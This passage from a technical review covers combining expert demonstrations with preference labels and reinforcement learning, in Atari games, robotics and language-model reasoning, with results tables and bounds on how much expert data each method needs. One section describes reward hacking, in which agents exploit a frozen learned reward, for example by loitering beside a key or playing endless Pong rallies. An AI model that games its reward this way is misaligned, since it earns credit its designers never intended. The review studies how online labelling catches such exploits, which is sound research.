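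The full schedule used 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and 6,300 during practice. Labelling slowed during training, ending at about a tenth of its initial rate. Other runs used a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels (3,400, 1,700 and 1,133).

The table gives average scores for the nine games. In the third and fourth columns, a program made the comparisons, always preferring the clip that earned more points in the game. The last column shows DQfD, which used the same demonstrations and took the game's real score as its reward.

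| Game | Expert's demonstrations | 6,800 labels, no demonstrations | 6,800 labels, demonstrations and automatic labels | Demonstrations and the real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
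| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Q\*bert* | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are hard to find. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone achieved nothing, and in *Hero*, extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations. In *Q\*bert*, the shortest schedule with demonstrations beat the full schedule without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, often produced a clear improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set.

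According to the results section, adding comparisons to demonstrations also beat pure imitation in every game except *Private Eye*, although the abstract gives the number of games as only seven. In *Private Eye*, comparisons made performance much worse unless the automatic labels from step 5 were included.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance. This is plausible because demonstrating takes much less time than labelling. At the 750 labels an hour that the study assumes, the full labelling schedule takes about nine hours, while the demonstrations last between 12 and 84 minutes per game.

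In *Enduro*, demonstrations made the agent worse. The expert played poorly, and agents in every condition outscored them, so the imitation term pulled the agent towards worse play. Phasing that term out during training helped in *Enduro* but hurt in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the agent still needed the expert's example. A fixed schedule for withdrawing the expert has the same weakness here as in Affinita and colleagues' experiments, since the right moment differs from task to task.

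### How real annotators compared

Most of the labels in the 2018 study came from the program, which produced them immediately and always in line with the game's score. The researchers also hired contractors with no background in reinforcement learning and repeated the combined method with their labels, using the full schedule and half of it. Compared with the program's labels, the contractors' labels gave better results only in *Beamrider*, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*.

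Part of the difference was carelessness. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which has little effect in most games but a large one in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also judged play by standards other than the game's score. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Their labels also arrived only about every six hours, or every twelve rounds of practice, whereas the program's arrived after each round. Results from a synthetic judge therefore somewhat overstate what people would achieve.

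### Reward hacking, and why late labels catch it

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the reward's designers did not want. To test for it, the researchers took the reward model from a successful run of each game, stopped its training, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This agent did not do significantly better in any game than one whose reward model kept learning alongside it, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the predicted reward rose steadily while the real score collapsed.

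One weakness was that the learned rewards matched the game's rewards well over long stretches of play but only roughly from moment to moment. For example, a reward model might reward standing next to a key as well as picking it up. It would rank most ordinary clips correctly, since players who reach the key usually take it. But an agent trained on this reward could stay next to the key and collect reward forever.

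If the annotator is still comparing clips, some of the pairs will soon include this loitering. If the model gives a loitering clip a total reward of 5 and a clip of the agent taking the key and moving on a total of 3, it predicts an 88% chance that the person prefers the loitering. When the person chooses the other clip, the loss is 2.1, and training reduces the reward for standing still. Labels collected beforehand are unlikely to contain this comparison, however many there are, because earlier agents had no reason to loiter. DAgger applies the same principle to actions by having the expert label situations that the learner gets into.

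Christiano and colleagues had seen a simpler version of the problem. When they collected all the labels at the start of training, their *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. Collecting labels during training doesn't fully prevent the problem either. In the 2018 study, scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, although the hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. The method also needs annotators who can recognise the exploit, which is easier in an Atari game than in tasks that people find hard to judge.

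### Training the reward model on demonstrations too

In the 2018 protocol, demonstrations mainly train the policy, and reach the reward model only through the optional labels in step 5. The usual method for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), separates the two even more strictly. Developers first train the model to imitate written answers, then train a reward model on comparisons alone, and finally improve the language model against that reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use both kinds of data for the reward. Their method, AIHF, looks for reward parameters θ that maximise

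w₁ L₁(π_θ) + L₂(R_θ).

R_θ is the reward model, and π_θ is the best policy under that reward, allowing for a penalty on straying too far from the initial model. L₁ measures how likely that policy is to produce the demonstrations, L₂ measures how well the reward predicts people's comparisons, and w₁ sets the balance. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy with reinforcement learning on the current reward.
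2. Draw a demonstration, an answer from the current policy and a pair of compared answers. Then change θ in the direction

w₁ [∇R(demonstration) − ∇R(policy's answer)] + (1 − P) [∇R(preferred) − ∇R(rejected)],

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice. The first bracket raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers that of the policy's own answer. On average it cancels out once the policy behaves like the demonstrators. The 2018 automatic labels did something similar, but only with clips from the start of training, whereas AIHF uses the current policy throughout. With w₁ = 0, the demonstrations drop out of reward learning and the method becomes ordinary RLHF.

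Li and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified case in which the model picks from a fixed list of answers. There, RLHF in effect adds a reward estimated from demonstrations to one estimated from comparisons, regardless of how much data supports each. AIHF averages the two resulting policies, giving more weight to the larger dataset. Suppose there are two possible answers, and 60 of 100 demonstrations use answer A, but people prefer A in only one of four comparisons. The odds for A are 60 to 40 in the demonstrations and 1 to 3 in the comparisons. Adding the rewards multiplies these odds, so RLHF chooses A 33% of the time, and the four comparisons outweigh the hundred demonstrations. AIHF pools the counts and chooses A in 61 out of 104 cases, or 59%.

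Pooling makes sense if both datasets reflect the same preferences. If people write mediocre answers but recognise good ones, a large set of demonstrations would dilute the more useful comparisons, and w₁ would have to be small.

In experiments with language models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, AIHF outscored RLHF at several ratios of demonstrations to comparisons. It also did better on six standard benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model. But another learned reward model scored the smaller models' outputs, and their "demonstrations" were preferred answers written by a language model, so those results are indirect evidence about human judgement. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents AIHF as a way to connect supervised and reinforcement-based alignment.

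### Getting comparisons without asking for them

Robotics researchers have found ways to get comparisons from existing data. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, with no additional human preference labels. Software created the comparisons by ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, a video of the requested task above one of a different task, and a video played forwards above one that partly rewinds. For successful demonstrations, the model also learned to predict how far the task had progressed.

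The comparisons taught Robometer to recognise failure. When it learned from progress alone, its ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts in recordings from new scenes had a correlation of 0.31 with the true order. The correlation rose to 0.54 with comparisons and to 0.64 when the comparisons included failed attempts. When Robometer supplied the reward for a real robot arm, up to 45 minutes of practice raised the arm's success rate on a single-stage task from 20% to 85%, measured over 20 test attempts. People were needed only to reset the scene. With an earlier reward model, RoboReward, the arm reached 55%, because RoboReward often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object and the arm learned from those false rewards. Faulty learned rewards are therefore still a practical problem. Robometer did better without new labels during practice, so broad training data may replace some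 of the online checking that the Atari agents needed.

Takeovers can supply comparisons as well. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) learn a cost, the opposite of a reward, from operators who may react late. They assume that a stretch of driving that ended in a takeover was worse than one that did not, provided the operator was at least as strict during the stretch without a takeover. Operators rate their own delay on a four-point scale, from stepping in after a minor slip to being too late to prevent a crash. The researchers then use the Bradley–Terry formula to work out which actions within the stretch were at fault, so their method, unlike Sirius, does not need a reaction time fixed in advance.

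The table shows how often the trained car crashed or left its proper lanes in three simulated settings. The middle column gives the results for a cost learned from separate questions about pairs of clips, with at least as many questions as takeovers.

| Setting | HG-DAgger | Separate comparisons | Comparisons from takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 32% | 24% |
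| Junction | 45% | 46% | 40% |

The large gain on the motorway could have several causes. The operator took over more than 2,200 times there, and the system can compare each takeover with many uneventful stretches, so it had far more pairs than you would expect from the number of questions. It also used unsupervised drives whose crashes it labelled automatically. Without those drives, the failure rate was 50%, still well below the alternatives.

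In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) extract comparisons from before and after a person takes over from a robot, using 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a real robot arm. Before the takeover, each moment counts as better than the next, on the assumption that people step in after things have been getting worse. After the takeover, the corrected path counts as better than the one the robot had planned. The earlier comparisons were best for predicting when a person would step in, and the later ones worked well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. The results held for people whose corrections were not in the training data. No robot has yet been trained on the learned values.

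Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, did retrain real robots, and they skipped the reward model. In their method, PHIL, the operator wears a headset that shows where the robot arm is about to move, and takes over if the planned movement looks wrong. The policy keeps proposing movements during the takeover. PHIL pairs each rejected proposal A⁻ with the movement A⁺ that the arm actually made over the same 1.5 seconds, and minimises

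−log σ(β [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)]).

Here ℓ is the policy's ordinary imitation loss, β sets how sharply to separate the two movements, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Bradley–Terry loss with −βℓ in place of the total reward, so training directly makes the operator's movement more likely than the robot's.

With five episodes of corrections, PHIL averaged 70.3% success against HG-DAgger's 44.0% for one type of policy, and 76.9% against 57.8% for a pretrained vision-language-action model. But the HG-DAgger operators had no preview, so these differences reflect both a new way of collecting corrections and a new way of learning from them. A further test separated the two effects on four tasks, using the fewest demonstrations. Each cell in the table is an average over 100 attempts from that test.

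| How operators gave the five episodes of corrections | Copying the corrections | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| Three episodes without it, two with it | 52% | 12% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |

Preference training did better than simple copying only when every correction came from the preview. With mixed corrections it nearly always failed, while copying did almost as well as PHIL at its best. One possible reason is that corrections made without the preview often begin after something has gone wrong, so the preferred movement is a recovery, while corrections made with it continue the task. Copying can learn from both kinds of example, but training that pushes the policy away from every rejected movement may receive contradictory signals.

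## How are expert solutions mixed into the training of language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the problem and the text so far are the situation, and the next token is the action. A demonstration is a worked solution, usually with the reasoning written out. Many maths problems have a known final answer, so a program can check each attempt and give a reward of one or zero, without a reward model trained on preferences.

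Developers usually fine-tune the model on written solutions (behaviour cloning), then apply reinforcement learning to its own attempts. Since 2025, many researchers have tried to merge the two stages. In most of their experiments the expert is a stronger language model, so the results show how much exploration an expert can save but are only indirect evidence of how much human work it can save.

### When every attempt fails

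The reinforcement-learning algorithm in most of this work is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts each problem several times, often eight, and attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and the advantage is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts 92% of the time.

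In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that differ in their use of demonstrations. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For R1, it first fine-tuned the same pretrained model on a few thousand written solutions, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. R1-Zero could learn without demonstrations because the pretrained model already solved some problems. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that DeepSeek saw much smaller gains with less capable models.

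### Expert solutions among the model's own attempts

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LUFFY, a method that replaces one of the eight attempts with a correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1, so the group always contains at least one success. LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation, so if the model's seven attempts all fail, the expert's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the expert's advantage falls to 0.125, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. The expert's influence on each problem therefore fades as the model learns to solve it, without anyone having to set a schedule.

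The expert's tokens don't come from the model's own policy. Reinforcement learning normally corrects for this with an importance weight, which is the probability the model gives a token divided by the probability the expert gave it. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1, because the expert, DeepSeek-R1, divides text into tokens differently and its probabilities would be awkward to recompute. The weight is then π, the model's own probability for the expert's token. Training pushes the model toward this token with a strength proportional to π(1 − π), which is tiny when π is small. It would therefore mostly reinforce expert tokens the model was already likely to produce and have little effect on unlikely ones, which may be those the model most needs to learn.

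LUFFY therefore replaces π with

f(π) = π / (π + 0.1).

This raises the push from 0.0099 to 0.082 for a token to which the model gives a 1% chance, and lowers it from 0.25 to 0.069 for a token with a 50% chance.

Yan and colleagues used LUFFY to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 45,000 problems. Its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 19.0 to 50.1. Reinforcement learning alone reached 45.5, fine-tuning alone 44.1, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning 48.2. The difference was largest when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model at maths, on a hard set of problems. Its training reward fell to zero with reinforcement learning alone but rose steadily with LUFFY.

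LUFFY also kept the model's outputs more diverse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and a model with entropy near zero writes almost the same thing every time. Entropy came close to zero after about 200 training steps under reinforcement learning alone, but stayed higher throughout training with LUFFY. Without the function f, LUFFY's entropy fell even faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the early lead from the expert's solutions disappeared.

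### The baseline that contained bugs

LUFFY's lead of 1.9 points over fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did not hold up. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs in widely used training software that had weakened the fine-tuned models. To save memory, the software processes a batch in several parts and adds up their gradients, the adjustments computed from each part. With one common memory-saving setting, the software used only the first part's gradients to update the model. The other bug weighted every part equally in the average loss, even when some contained far fewer tokens. The mixed methods ran on different software, without the more damaging bug.

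The table gives average scores on the same six maths benchmarks, all for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Score in the original paper | Score in the rerun or corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |
| SRFT, the best published mixed method | 53.2 | Not rerun |

The two-stage method still beat every mixed method on maths when reinforcement learning stopped after 50 steps instead of 500, and it used less computing. With Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected two-stage method averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method. Fine-tuning matters more for this model because its pretraining included little maths. After fine-tuning, the model earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of reinforcement learning, whereas the mixed methods started near zero. The prompt could explain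 part of the Llama gap, since earlier studies used a simpler one for Llama.

The bugs probably don't explain the whole difference on Qwen either. When Limozin and colleagues left both bugs in place, fine-tuning scored 48.3 on a slightly different set of six benchmarks, while the original paper's scores on that set average about 44. But the corrected result comes from three complete training runs, and the gap to LUFFY is many times the variation between them.

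In this comparison, every method had an expert solution to each of about 46,000 problems. With so many demonstrations, fine-tuning can produce most of the improvement before practice begins, so the result is less informative about cases where expert solutions are scarce.

### Imitation as a side objective

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, used fewer demonstrations (5,000 for maths) and a separate set of 20,000 practice problems. DeepSeek-R1 was again the expert. The learner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had been trained as a general assistant and already had a concise style. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the expert's long solutions, its accuracy first dropped, then rose above the starting level, and finally slipped as the model overfitted.

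Their method, CHORD, trains on both objectives at once:

L = (1 − μ) L_GRPO + μ L_imitation.

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which μ starts at 1 and later switches to 0. CHORD-μ, one version of CHORD, gradually lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps. Every fixed value of μ that Zhang and colleagues tried did worse than this schedule, and some did worse than reinforcement learning alone.

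A second version, CHORD-φ, keeps μ at 0.1 but weights each expert token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's own probability for that token. The weight is largest at p = 0.5 and small for tokens the model was already very likely or very unlikely to produce. The small weight on unlikely tokens keeps them from disrupting what the model already does well.

The table compares how strongly different methods raise the score of a single expert token. The values are calculated from the methods' formulas and leave out the advantage and any overall weight such as μ.

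| Model's probability for the expert's token | Ordinary imitation | Importance weight alone | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.0098 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |

Ordinary imitation produces the strongest updates on surprising tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding imitation to reinforcement learning made entropy rise sharply. Importance weighting alone made entropy collapse. LUFFY and CHORD-φ both keep entropy between these extremes, LUFFY mainly by strengthening updates on unlikely tokens and CHORD-φ by weakening updates on tokens the model already predicts confidently.

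These are the maths results. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Method | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 659 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 1,423 |
| Best fine-tuned model, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 4,830 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 6,081 |
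| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 2,444 |

The expert's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens. CHORD-μ's answers were almost exactly that long, while CHORD-φ scored about as well or better with answers less than half as long.

Zhang and colleagues also taught Llama 3.2 3B to use software tools, with 500 demonstrations and 5,000 practice tasks. CHORD-φ scored 78.5, compared with 77.1 for reinforcement learning alone, so the demonstrations added little to a skill the model could mostly learn by practising. With a weaker expert whose style was closer to the learner's, CHORD still did better than its baselines, and the methods that rely most on imitation sometimes gained more from this expert than from DeepSeek-R1. The strongest expert may therefore not be the best one for a given learner.

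Limozin and colleagues did not test CHORD. Another group reran CHORD on the data and base model used for LUFFY, and it scored 45.2 on the six maths benchmarks, just below the 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone. That base model had no established style to preserve, which may be one reason CHORD helped less.

### Openings for the model to complete

An expert can also start a solution and leave the rest to the model. The closer the opening takes the model to the answer, the more often its own attempts succeed and earn a reward. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, shorten the opening as training proceeds:

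1. Set the share p of the solution that the model may see. It starts high and falls smoothly to zero.
2. For a solution of L sentences, toss L coins that each land heads with probability p. The number of heads is the number of opening sentences shown.
3. Let the model finish the solution, and reward it if the final answer is right.
4. Train on the reward for the model's part, and train the model to imitate the expert's part.

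With eight sentences and p = 0.5, the model receives three to five of them 71% of the time, but occasionally just one or as many as seven. This variation avoids the instability that Liu and colleagues observed when all openings became one sentence shorter at once. An earlier method used openings of random length until the end of training, so the model never adapted to working without them.

The imitation in step 4 turned out to be necessary. With only openings and reward, small models did worse than with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and Llama 3.2 1B did worse than with fine-tuning alone. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so models are slow to learn anything new from it. With imitation added, UFT matched the two-stage method on small models. Across models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, it generally outscored both fine-tuning alone and reinforcement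 learning alone on school maths, an arithmetic game and logic puzzles.

Liu and colleagues also prove how much an opening can help in the worst case. Suppose a solution takes H steps with B options at each. For any method that learns from reward alone, there is a problem on which it must try at least

B^H / 4

complete solutions to reach a 50% success rate. UFT needs a number that grows only as B H⁵ log B. With four options and 20 steps, these expressions come to about 270 billion and 18 million, leaving out the constant in the second. With ten steps, the second is actually the larger. A pretrained language model also starts with good guesses about each step, so real problems are much easier than this worst case.

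Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, describe two related methods. BREAD starts new attempts from intermediate points in an expert's solution. Prefix-RFT uses openings of random length and imitates only the expert tokens where the model is most uncertain. Zhong and colleagues argue that such methods don't account for cases where the model is given a good opening and still gets the answer wrong. Their own method, MOER, replaces a failed completion with the expert's full solution. The opening shrinks from all of the expert's reasoning to a tenth of it. MOER also treats the model's completion as expert data, because the model would rarely have reached that point by itself.

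Training collapsed when failed completions were not replaced, and the best model from that run averaged 46.2 on the six maths benchmarks, compared with 49.1 for the full method. On the same benchmarks, LUFFY scored 48.4 and Prefix-RFT 44.3. On a programming benchmark, MOER solved 38.3% of problems and LUFFY 33.8%.

MOER's score of 49.1 is only 0.9 points above the 48.2 that Zhong and colleagues report for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. But the 48.2 and all the individual scores behind it are identical to those in the LUFFY paper, so they don't include the corrections by Limozin and colleagues. The corrected score is 57.0, well above MOER's. A more lenient test by Limozin and colleagues is unlikely to explain the gap, since LUFFY scored lower in their rerun than in the one by Zhong and colleagues.

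MOER seems to preserve variety. One measure of variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, because a model that repeats itself gains little from extra attempts. On AIME 2025, a fine-tuned model was slightly ahead of MOER with up to 16 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, MOER solved 66.7% of the problems and the fine-tuned model 60.5%, while LUFFY did about as well as MOER. However, the fine-tuned model's benchmark scores match those in the LUFFY paper, so the bugs had probably weakened it too.

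### Advice only where the model is unsure

Most tokens in an expert's solution are routine wording or follow from what came before. MENTOR, the method from Jiang and colleagues, tries to use the expert only at the points where the solution could go in different directions. At each step t, it draws the next token from a mixture of the model's probabilities π and the expert's π*:

π_mix = (1 − w_t) π + w_t π*, with w_t = min(1, H_t / γ).

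H_t is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and γ is the entropy value that only 5% of tokens in the batch exceed. At those tokens, the expert decides alone. At all other tokens, the expert's share is proportional to H_t.

Suppose γ is 1 and the model is choosing between "factor" and "expand", with a 50% chance for each. The entropy is 0.69, so the expert's share is 69%. If the expert gives "factor" a 90% chance, the mixture gives it

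0.31 × 50% + 0.69 × 90% = 78%.

A few tokens later, the model gives "so" a 99% chance of being the next word, with "okay" as the only alternative. The entropy is now 0.056, so even if the expert gives "okay" a 90% chance, the mixture still gives "so" 94%. The expert has changed the approach to the problem but barely affected the model's style.

Running both models for every token would be slow, so the learner drafts several tokens and the expert processes them all at once. MENTOR keeps each drafted token with probability min(1, π_mix/π) and redraws the first one it rejects, so that the output follows the mixture π_mix exactly.

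The model also makes ordinary attempts without the expert. A mixed attempt counts only if its reward exceeds the average reward of the ordinary attempts, so advice that leads to a wrong answer has no effect on training. The weight on mixed attempts falls to zero over 120 steps.

Jiang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for wanting several different routes to the answer. If a model can reach K correct and M incorrect solutions to a problem and is right with probability C, its entropy over whole solutions cannot exceed

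H_b(C) + C log K + (1 − C) log M,

where H_b(C) = −C log C − (1 − C) log(1 − C). Suppose the model can reach 1,000 solutions and its success rate rises from 50% to 90%. If only one solution is correct, this limit falls from the equivalent of 63 equally likely solutions to about 3. If 100 are correct, it falls from 600 to 172. Copying a single expert solution resembles the case with one correct route.

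The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, six in maths and three in science and general knowledge.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 20.6 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| LUFFY | 21.5 | 31.1 | 42.8 |
| QuestA, which supplies the first half of the expert's solution | 19.0 | 31.8 | 44.1 |
| MENTOR | 23.8 | 35.3 | 46.7 |

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, MENTOR also improved pass@32 by an average of 9.2%, while reinforcement learning alone either left it unchanged or lowered it. MENTOR's models learned to write "verify" and "check" more often, as the expert does, but they picked up less of the expert's "okay" and "wait" than LUFFY's models did.

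The comparison lacks a model that was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, the baseline that overturned LUFFY's result. The experts also differ, since LUFFY and QuestA used fixed solutions by DeepSeek-R1, while MENTOR consulted a smaller model throughout training.

### Hints for agents that use tools

An agent that searches the web may need dozens of actions before it can answer a question, so its early attempts at hard tasks often all fail. In Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, the expert supplies a list of actions, such as search terms and pages to open, without any reasoning. The method, ActGuide-RL, uses as little of the list as possible:

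1. The agent attempts the task eight times without help.
2. If any attempt succeeds, training uses these attempts as they are.
3. If all fail, the system adds the first k actions to the prompt as a suggested plan, and the agent tries again.
4. A binary search finds the smallest k that leads to a success. It tries half the list first, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on.
5. Training includes the guided attempts, but adjusts the probability of each token as if the hint were not in the prompt.

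Step 5 matters because the agent won't have hints when people use it. The importance weight is the token's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. Both probabilities come from the same model, so unlike LUFFY, the method can calculate the weight exactly.

Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,000 search tasks and tested it on four sets of questions that require web research.

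| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 25.2% | 12.1% | 18.0% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with action hints | 35.9% | 39.9% | 37.0% | 20.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 36.9% | 32.2% | 17.0% | 26.3% |

Hints and fine-tuning each scored higher on two benchmarks. GAIA and XBench have only about 100 questions each, so the one-point difference on GAIA amounts to a single question. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned on 4,000 complete recordings that included reasoning, whereas the hints contained only actions. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on unrelated tests. On graduate-level science questions, the fine-tuned agent scored 29.9% and the agent trained with hints scored 36.9%.

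Giving hints even when the agent could manage without them reduced success on WebWalkerQA from 39.9% to 23.8%, so withholding unneeded hints was an important part of the method. Ji and colleagues also tried letting the agent make unguided attempts and training it to match the token probabilities it would have had with the hint. This resembles DAgger, because the advice applies to situations the learner reached by itself, but advice about each step is of limited use if the agent never gets near the answer. This variant did slightly better on GAIA but scored only 30.3% on WebWalkerQA and 26.0% on XBench.

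### Who the expert is

| Method | Expert | What the expert supplies |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY and MOER | DeepSeek-R1 | A full solution to each of about 45,000 problems |
| CHORD | DeepSeek-R1 | 5,000 maths solutions, or 500 examples of tool use |
| UFT | The source of the training set's own solutions | Openings of solutions, usually no more than ten sentences long in full |
| MENTOR, with Qwen | A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | Next-token probabilities during practice on 8,889 problems |
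| ActGuide-RL | Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter search agent | Lists of actions for 2,000 tasks |

When the expert is a model, producing another thousand solutions just takes computing time, so researchers have little reason to limit how many they use. A human expert could fill some of these roles more easily than others. Nobody could give a probability for every possible next token, as MENTOR requires. People could write 6,000-token solutions, but they would rarely do so for thousands of problems. The short solutions in UFT are closer to what a teacher might write.

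Lists of actions may be the easiest to get from people, because software can record what they click and type while they work. Ji and colleagues cite such records as the motivation for their method, but their experiments used actions from the search agent, taken only from attempts that ended in a correct answer. To imitate the messiness of human records, they inserted irrelevant actions at random. The success rate hardly changed when these made up 10% of the list, but at 20% it fell from 35.9% to 29.1% on GAIA. Real records would also contain mistakes that seemed sensible at the time, which could mislead an agent more than random actions do.

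## How many expert labels does mixing save in theory?

Theorists compare imitation methods by how much expert data a learner needs to perform nearly as well as the expert. Asking the expert about the learner's own attempts saves nothing in general when data is counted in whole demonstrations, but it can save a great deal when data is counted in single labelled situations and mistakes are easy to repair. Combining demonstrations with questions can require far less expert data than either alone, but the only proof so far is for a specially constructed example.

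### Counting whole demonstrations

In the bounds below, H is the number of steps in an episode, R is the highest total reward possible in an episode, and n is the number of demonstrations. B is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and log B measures the information needed to single one out. For neural networks, which have infinitely many possible settings, similar measures of complexity can replace log B. J now stands for expected total reward, so higher is better.

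Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual penalty for giving the expert's action a low probability. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the expert's policy is among the B candidates. Leaving out constants, they prove that

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ R log B / n.

If each step can earn up to one point, the maximum total reward R equals the episode length H, so the loss grows in proportion to H, whereas the classical bound for cloning, εT², grows with the square of the episode length, written there as T.

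The two results are compatible. The classical argument bounds the chance of at least one mistake in an episode by multiplying the average error per step, ε, by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly, at roughly log B / n. An episode with a mistake in it loses at most R, however many more mistakes follow. The clone and the expert also behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever is in control. The bound therefore holds even if the demonstrations don't cover what happens after the first mistake.

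Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound for every set of policies, even if it asks the expert about every state the learner reaches. Their example has only two states, and an episode stays in whichever one it starts in. If each episode has a 1 in n chance of starting in the rarer state, there is about a 37% chance that the learner has not seen that state after n episodes. A learner that then guesses wrong loses a point at every step of an episode that starts there, so the expected loss is on the order of H/n. Questioning the expert doesn't help, because the learner cannot ask about a state it has not reached.

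DAgger can still save demonstrations if the policy uses a separate rule for each step of the episode. The table shows the bounds when R = H, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The complexity of one rule is b, measured the same way as log B, and μ is the most reward a single mistake can lose if the expert then takes over (written u in DAgger's classical bound).

| Policy | Cloning | DAgger |
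|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | H b / n | μ H b / n |
| A separate rule for each step | H² b / n | μ H b / n |

Almost all practical systems use the same network at every step, so the first row applies. In that row, DAgger's guarantee is better only if a mistake lowers the score by less than one point.

Foster and colleagues cloned trained networks on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, rescaling rewards to keep the expert's total the same. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the clone's shortfall. The shortfall did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, probably because longer strings require a more complex policy.

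### Counting single labels

In the two-state example, an expert who labels a whole episode gives the same answer H times, when once would be enough. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count labelled states instead of trajectories. Their comparison depends on the recoverability, μ, and the cost ratio, C, which is the cost of one label on request divided by the cost of one step of a demonstration. They expect C to be at least 1.

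Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks one question per episode:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight, 1/B.
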